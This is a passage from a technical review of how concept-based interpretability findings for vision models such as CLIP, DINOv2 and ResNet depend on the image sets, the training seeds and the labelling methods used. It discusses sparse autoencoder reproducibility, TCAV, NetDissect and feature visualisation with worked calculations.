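CLIP's shift on birds is also limited evidence that the model lacked concepts. On ImageNet, the simple penalty kept CLIP's activations almost unchanged and still gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the change under ordinary fine-tuning was unnecessary for that task. The same could be true on CUB. Fine-tuning CLIP on CUB with the same penalty would test this. If accuracy stayed at 80% or higher while the word labels hardly changed, CLIP would not have needed the shift to learn the birds.

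The difference between DINOv2 and CLIP more likely comes from the encoders, because Dorszewski and colleagues used the same dataset, tool and learning rate for both. It is still unclear whether DINOv2 had the necessary field marks from the start. The tests by Onda and colleagues need a text encoder, which DINOv2 doesn't have, so the evidence for DINOv2's stability comes only from the coarse word list.

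The same model can also appear changed by one measure and unchanged by another. Names-only training on CUB raised the smallest OpenAI model's single-attribute score only from 64.2% to 65.3%. A CLIP model could gain many units for organisms in general yet barely improve at distinguishing a black crown from a grey one.

Dorszewski and colleagues compared each model only before and after fine-tuning, so they may also have missed changes that appeared and then reversed during training. In the names-only run with DFN5B, the description score on new NABirds classes rose by 1.7 points and then fell by 1.9. Comparing the original model with the kept checkpoint would show a change of only 0.1 points.

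## How far a concept-based finding depends on the images and the training run

The fine-tuning studies had different results partly because they measured concepts with different tools. But even with one model and one tool, the concepts a researcher reports can change with the photographs used to find them or the random seed used to train an SAE. Someone who finds that a concept is missing on bird images needs to know how much these factors matter before concluding that ImageNet is the cause.

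### One network, two sets of labelled photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied three explanation methods to a single ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Each method explained the model twice, once with the concepts labelled in ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with those labelled in Pascal (10,103 images).

The simplest method predicts the network's output from the concept labels alone, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. For the class "arena/hockey", ADE20K gave concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink, whereas Pascal gave plaything and road. For a corn field, ADE20K gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, but the Pascal list included tyre and dog. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's, so they have far more chances to coincide with something else in Pascal.

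NetDissect, an older tool, labels single units with concepts. It scores how well a concept matches a unit by dividing the number of pixels where the unit is strongly active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared 123 units that received a label from both ADE20K and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. For example, unit 239 was labeled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal.

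Perhaps unit 239 responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled this out because only seven of the 69 units passed the usual overlap threshold of 0.04 for both of their names. This seems too quick, because the overlap also depends on how common a concept is in the images. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 1,000 pixels, which include all 20 horse pixels in an image set. The overlap is 20/1,000 = 0.02, which fails the threshold even though the unit is strongly active on every horse pixel. If those 1,000 pixels instead included 200 horse pixels, again all those in the set, the overlap would be 0.2, and "horse" could easily become the unit's name. A unit that responds to pool tables and horses could therefore get either name, depending on which is more common in the photographs.

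The third method, TCAV, learns a direction in the activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned directions for 32 concepts on ADE20K and again on Pascal. The directions separated images well within their own set, with an average AUROC of 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For "rock" the similarity was −0.02.

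Again, the two directions may disagree less than their low cosine similarity suggests. If two units always rise and fall together, one classifier can put all its weight on the first and another all its weight on the second. The cosine similarity between the classifiers is then zero, yet they give the same answer on every image. Applying the ADE20K direction for "rock" to Pascal's images would test whether it still finds rocks there. It would also help to learn the direction twice, on two halves of ADE20K. If those two directions had a similarity of only 0.1, the change of image set would explain almost none of the disagreement.

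The apparent meaning of a unit in an ImageNet network can also change with the image set. *Deephys* (2023) compared the images that most strongly activated units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 across several image sets. For one unit, these images came from very similar categories in ImageNet and in new photographs of the ImageNet classes, but from mostly different categories in sketches.

### Matching the photographs to the training data

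Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to choose labelled images that resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest replacing the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the chosen images to reproduce the original network's answers. The original last layer would reproduce them perfectly, so if the new layer falls short, the images don't contain enough information to determine what the network does. The new layer reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. When a bird classifier trained on CUB was imitated on CUB's test images, the accuracy was 89.3%.

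Following this advice literally means studying an ImageNet network on ImageNet, which can show what its features do there. But it can't show what a feature does on warblers, because ImageNet has so few of them. That requires photographs of warblers, and the resulting explanation holds only for similar photographs. To claim that a feature behaves consistently across ImageNet and warblers, we need to test it on both sets of photographs.

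For a CLIP encoder with an ImageNet-fitted dictionary, it isn't even clear whether to match the dictionary's training data or the encoder's.

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear probes on an ImageNet ResNet-18 to detect 112 of CUB's bird attributes. The median score was 2.3% for the attributes, compared with 65.9% for the bird species in a classifier trained on CUB. They argue that a model is unlikely to be recognising species by attributes that are harder to learn than the species themselves.

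The comparison isn't quite fair, since the species scores come from a network trained on birds and the attribute scores from one trained on ImageNet. The 2.3% also needs some interpretation. The score is a version of average precision that treats every attribute as if it occurred in one image out of 200, to match the 200 species. Take a detector that finds 80% of the birds with an attribute and wrongly flags 20% of the others. At a rate of one in 200, the share of its alarms that are correct is

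$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.005}{0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.995} = 0.02$$

A score of about 2% is compatible with a moderately good detector, and guessing would score about 0.5%. ImageNet features probably carry some information about most of these attributes, but the result is no evidence that a species classifier identifies species by checking for them.

### Unfamiliar objects and unreliable pictures

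Researchers can also study what a unit responds to through feature visualisation, which uses synthetic pictures instead of photographs. A computer starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels to make the unit more active. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes such pictures the way it processes photographs.

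They used Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and studied the units in its last layer because each one stands for a known class. If the synthetic picture made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. They measured the correlation between the activations in each layer and rescaled it so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

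A reviewer asked whether synthetic pictures activate different units from photographs of the same ImageNet class simply because the pictures are unlike anything in ImageNet. If so, photographs of unfamiliar objects should show the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two reference points with photographs from NINCO, a dataset that Bitterwolf and colleagues built from objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Some of its 64 categories occur in ImageNet-21K, so those are new only to networks trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar category still activated much more similar units than a synthetic picture and a photograph of the same ImageNet class did.

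So unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain why the synthetic pictures fail. Geirhos and colleagues don't rule out that these pictures are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Either way, a strange-looking visualisation of a feature is poor evidence that the feature fails on new photographs.

The NINCO result is also mildly encouraging for transfer, although Geirhos and colleagues were not testing for it. An ImageNet network processes two photographs of the same NINCO category more similarly than photographs of different NINCO categories, even though it never learned those categories. But the different categories may look very unlike each other. Two chipping sparrows would surely count as similar by this standard, but a chipping sparrow and a clay-coloured sparrow most likely would too, so the result does not show that the network can distinguish similar species.

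Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, got a less encouraging result for unfamiliar categories. They used a ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet, with 100 images per category. For each category $c$ they averaged the activations over the images and rescaled the average so that its entries add up to one. Call this typical pattern $Q_c$. They rescaled each image's own activations the same way to get $P$ and measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

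$$D(P \,\|\, Q_c) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q_c(k)}$$

If three units have a typical pattern of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the pattern (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.04, and an image with the pattern (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) has a divergence of 0.63.

Cats, dogs and cars had low divergences from their own patterns. Microscope images and rangoli (decorative South Asian floor patterns), two categories that ImageNet lacks, had much higher ones. The networks' labels for these two categories were also more scattered. The ResNet-50's most common label covered only 15% of the microscope images and 22% of the rangoli. By contrast, over 75% of the cat pictures received some cat label, and about 90% of the dog and car pictures received a correct label.

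It is hard to say how much of this comes from unfamiliarity. Rangoli designs differ a great deal, possibly more than cats do, and would look varied to any network. The labeling also made the familiar categories easier, because Ponde and colleagues merged all cat breeds into "cat" but had no such group for rangoli. Photographs of a bird species are more like NINCO's objects than like microscope slides, so I expect NINCO to be the better guide here.

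Their experiment with cat poses is more relevant to species. When sleeping cats were the typical pattern, standing cats had almost the same divergences as other sleeping cats. Any person can see the difference, but ImageNet training doesn't require a network to separate the two. Roads in Turkey, by contrast, differed clearly from a pattern built on roads in India. A category can therefore look coherent even though the measure misses a distinction inside it. The same would probably happen with two species of warbler, and a low divergence would then be a bad sign.

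### Training the same SAE twice

So far, the model's features have stayed fixed while the images changed. An SAE's features can also change from one training run to the next, because training starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

Researchers compare two runs by pairing each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other, so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible overall. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, did this for six types of SAE on two vision encoders and two language models. They fitted the vision SAEs to CLIP's and DINOv2's activations on ImageNet, so these are the ImageNet-fitted kind that transfer studies use.

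An ordinary SAE with 12,288 features on CLIP had only about 4,000 (about a third) whose direction recurred in other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Choi and colleagues also show examples from a Top-k SAE where the paired features respond to unrelated images.

A proposed method, ConSDL, works out the feature strengths separately for each activation by optimisation, instead of estimating them in one step. It raised the number of recurring features on CLIP to about 9,000. Averaged over all four models, the paired directions had a similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of paired features had a correlation of 0.78. The corresponding averages for the older SAEs, inferred from the reported gains, were about 0.71 and 0.57. So some of the variation comes from the training method and not from the encoder, although a quarter of the features still did not recur on CLIP.

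They tested SAEs on artificial activations mixed from known features, so they could check whether an SAE recovered those features. A Top-k SAE recovered the directions of 3,072 equally common features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but the similarity fell to 0.18 with 12,288 features. Recovery also got worse when a few features were common and most were rare. Nature photographs are full of rare details, so features for field marks may well be among the least reproducible, though these tests used no real images.

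Similar directions don't guarantee that two features do the same thing, since they may be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore removed a feature from the encoder's activations, removed its partner from another run instead, and compared the effects on the encoder's output. Call the two changes in the output $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The error is

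$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over a set of images, and a pair passes if it is at most 0.25. If both changes have the same size, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other to pass. Li trained five SAEs for each of three set-ups and sampled 128 features from each SAE.

| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per patch | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other runs, of 640 |
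|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

When Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the unshuffled pairs didn't pass by luck. But in the worst case, seven out of eight features had no partner with the same effect.

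The reason is easier to see from the vectors the features add at the layer itself. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ that of their strengths across all patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is 0.20, and the pair is within the limit. If the features are active on somewhat different patches and $\rho$ is 0.8, the error rises to 0.48, even though the directions are as close as before. Checking this error requires no further run through the later layers, and it predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each set-up.

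Li's numbers may be too pessimistic for the dictionaries in the transfer studies. Li's SAEs learned from only 4,000 photographs from COCO, a general image collection, and used far more features per patch than the 32 that some of the ImageNet-fitted SAEs allow. The SAEs that used the most features per patch had the lowest pass rate. Li also wanted to test whether features that pass keep their names in the other run, but the object labels covered too few features to tell.

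### How much of a loss comes from the new images

Measuring how much a change of images affects an SAE's features requires a second run on the original images with a different seed. Suppose 40% of the features in an SAE fitted on ImageNet have a close match in an SAE fitted on bird photographs. This doesn't show that the other 60% of ImageNet's concepts are of no use for birds. If two SAEs fitted on ImageNet with different seeds share only 45% of their features, the change of images explains just five of those 60 percentage points.

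The bird-fitted dictionary needs repeated runs as well, since it usually learns from far fewer photographs and may be less stable. (In Zhang and colleagues' swap of dictionaries on NABirds, a difference of a few tenths of a point would also have to be larger than the difference between seeds to mean anything.)

Coverage is especially sensitive to the training run. If training on ImageNet produces a feature for rust-coloured tails in half of all runs, a researcher with a single dictionary has an even chance of reporting that ImageNet doesn't teach this concept. The chance that five independent runs would all lack the feature is only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so the same report based on five such runs is much more convincing.

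Whether a feature is consistent, responding to the same thing on ImageNet and on bird images, doesn't depend on other training runs, because the feature is a fixed function once its SAE is trained. Other runs do matter for how far the finding extends. When Stevens and colleagues turned down the "blue feathers" feature and the prediction changed from blue jay to nutcracker, they learned something about that direction in CLIP. Li's figures suggest that another SAE might not learn the same feature.

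### A background that passes for a bird

A feature that appears in every run can still be mislabeled. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so any SAE fitted on these images is likely to learn a feature for water. If someone sees ducks and gulls in the images that activate it most and labels it "waterbird", finding the same feature in five more runs will seem to support the wrong label.

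Mislabeling a feature can look like successful transfer. For example, a feature fitted on ImageNet might respond to water, but its strongest images in both ImageNet and the new collection might show ducks. A researcher could then report that the concept "duck" transferred, even though the feature was consistently responding to water, not ducks.

The same features can also expose the problem. Choi and colleagues list auditing for hidden bias as one use of SAEs, and ConceptScope (2025), a tool for examining datasets through SAE features, detects the background bias in Waterbirds. The basic idea is to find features that are much more common in one class than in others but don't describe the class itself, and then examine the exceptions.

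For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds, with 90% of each in front of the expected background. A feature that responds only to water would separate the two groups with 90% accuracy and could be mistaken for a bird detector, but it would misclassify all 200 photographs with the unexpected background. A feature for webbed feet might also reach 90% overall, but its errors wouldn't be concentrated in those 200.

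Most species collections contain few such exceptions, so they would do little to help determine what Chatzoudis and colleagues' gull feature responds to. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their check has the same limitation. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a synthetic picture of a cow on grass will pass the check, even when the unit responds only to the grass.

### Whether different dictionaries hold the same information

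Two dictionaries can describe the same activations using different features. If they do, it hardly matters that the features don't match one by one.

There is some evidence that results can be stable across training runs even when individual features are not. Choi and colleagues tested how well the best one or five features could identify the classes of six image datasets. The scores barely changed between runs, even though the SAEs differed. A Top-k SAE on CLIP scored 0.46 with one feature and 0.53 with five, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 over three seeds. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that whole groups of directions recur across runs even when single features do not.

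Few of the failures can be explained by a feature in one run splitting into several in another. If that were the cause, adding up the right pieces should restore the feature. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of what each of the second SAE's features adds to the activations, and the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104, and from 1,790 to 1,852.

But this doesn't show that any information is missing. Take a layer where one direction stands for blue and another, at right angles, for bars. One SAE has a feature for each. The other has a feature for plain blue, one for plain bars, and one for barred blue, which points halfway between the two. Both reconstruct a blue jay at (1, 1) exactly, and a probe could find blue birds with either. Now remove the first SAE's blue feature from the jay, which takes away (1, 0). In the second SAE only "barred blue" is active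 on the jay, so all it can take away is some multiple of (1, 1). The best choice is half of it, and the error is

$$(1 - 0.5)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$$

which is twice Li's limit. The two SAEs contain the same information about the jay, and yet one of them offers no way to remove the blue and keep the bars.

The reply therefore supports the claim that a representation carries species information, and the practice of training a probe on a whole dictionary. It doesn't support statements about single features, such as "the model has a concept of blue feathers", because another run may divide the same activations into different features. Even when average scores are stable, a detail such as a rust-coloured tail could have a feature in one run and none in the next, since losing it would hardly change an average over six datasets. Reporting the score for each pair of similar species, separately for each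 seed, would show whether that happens.
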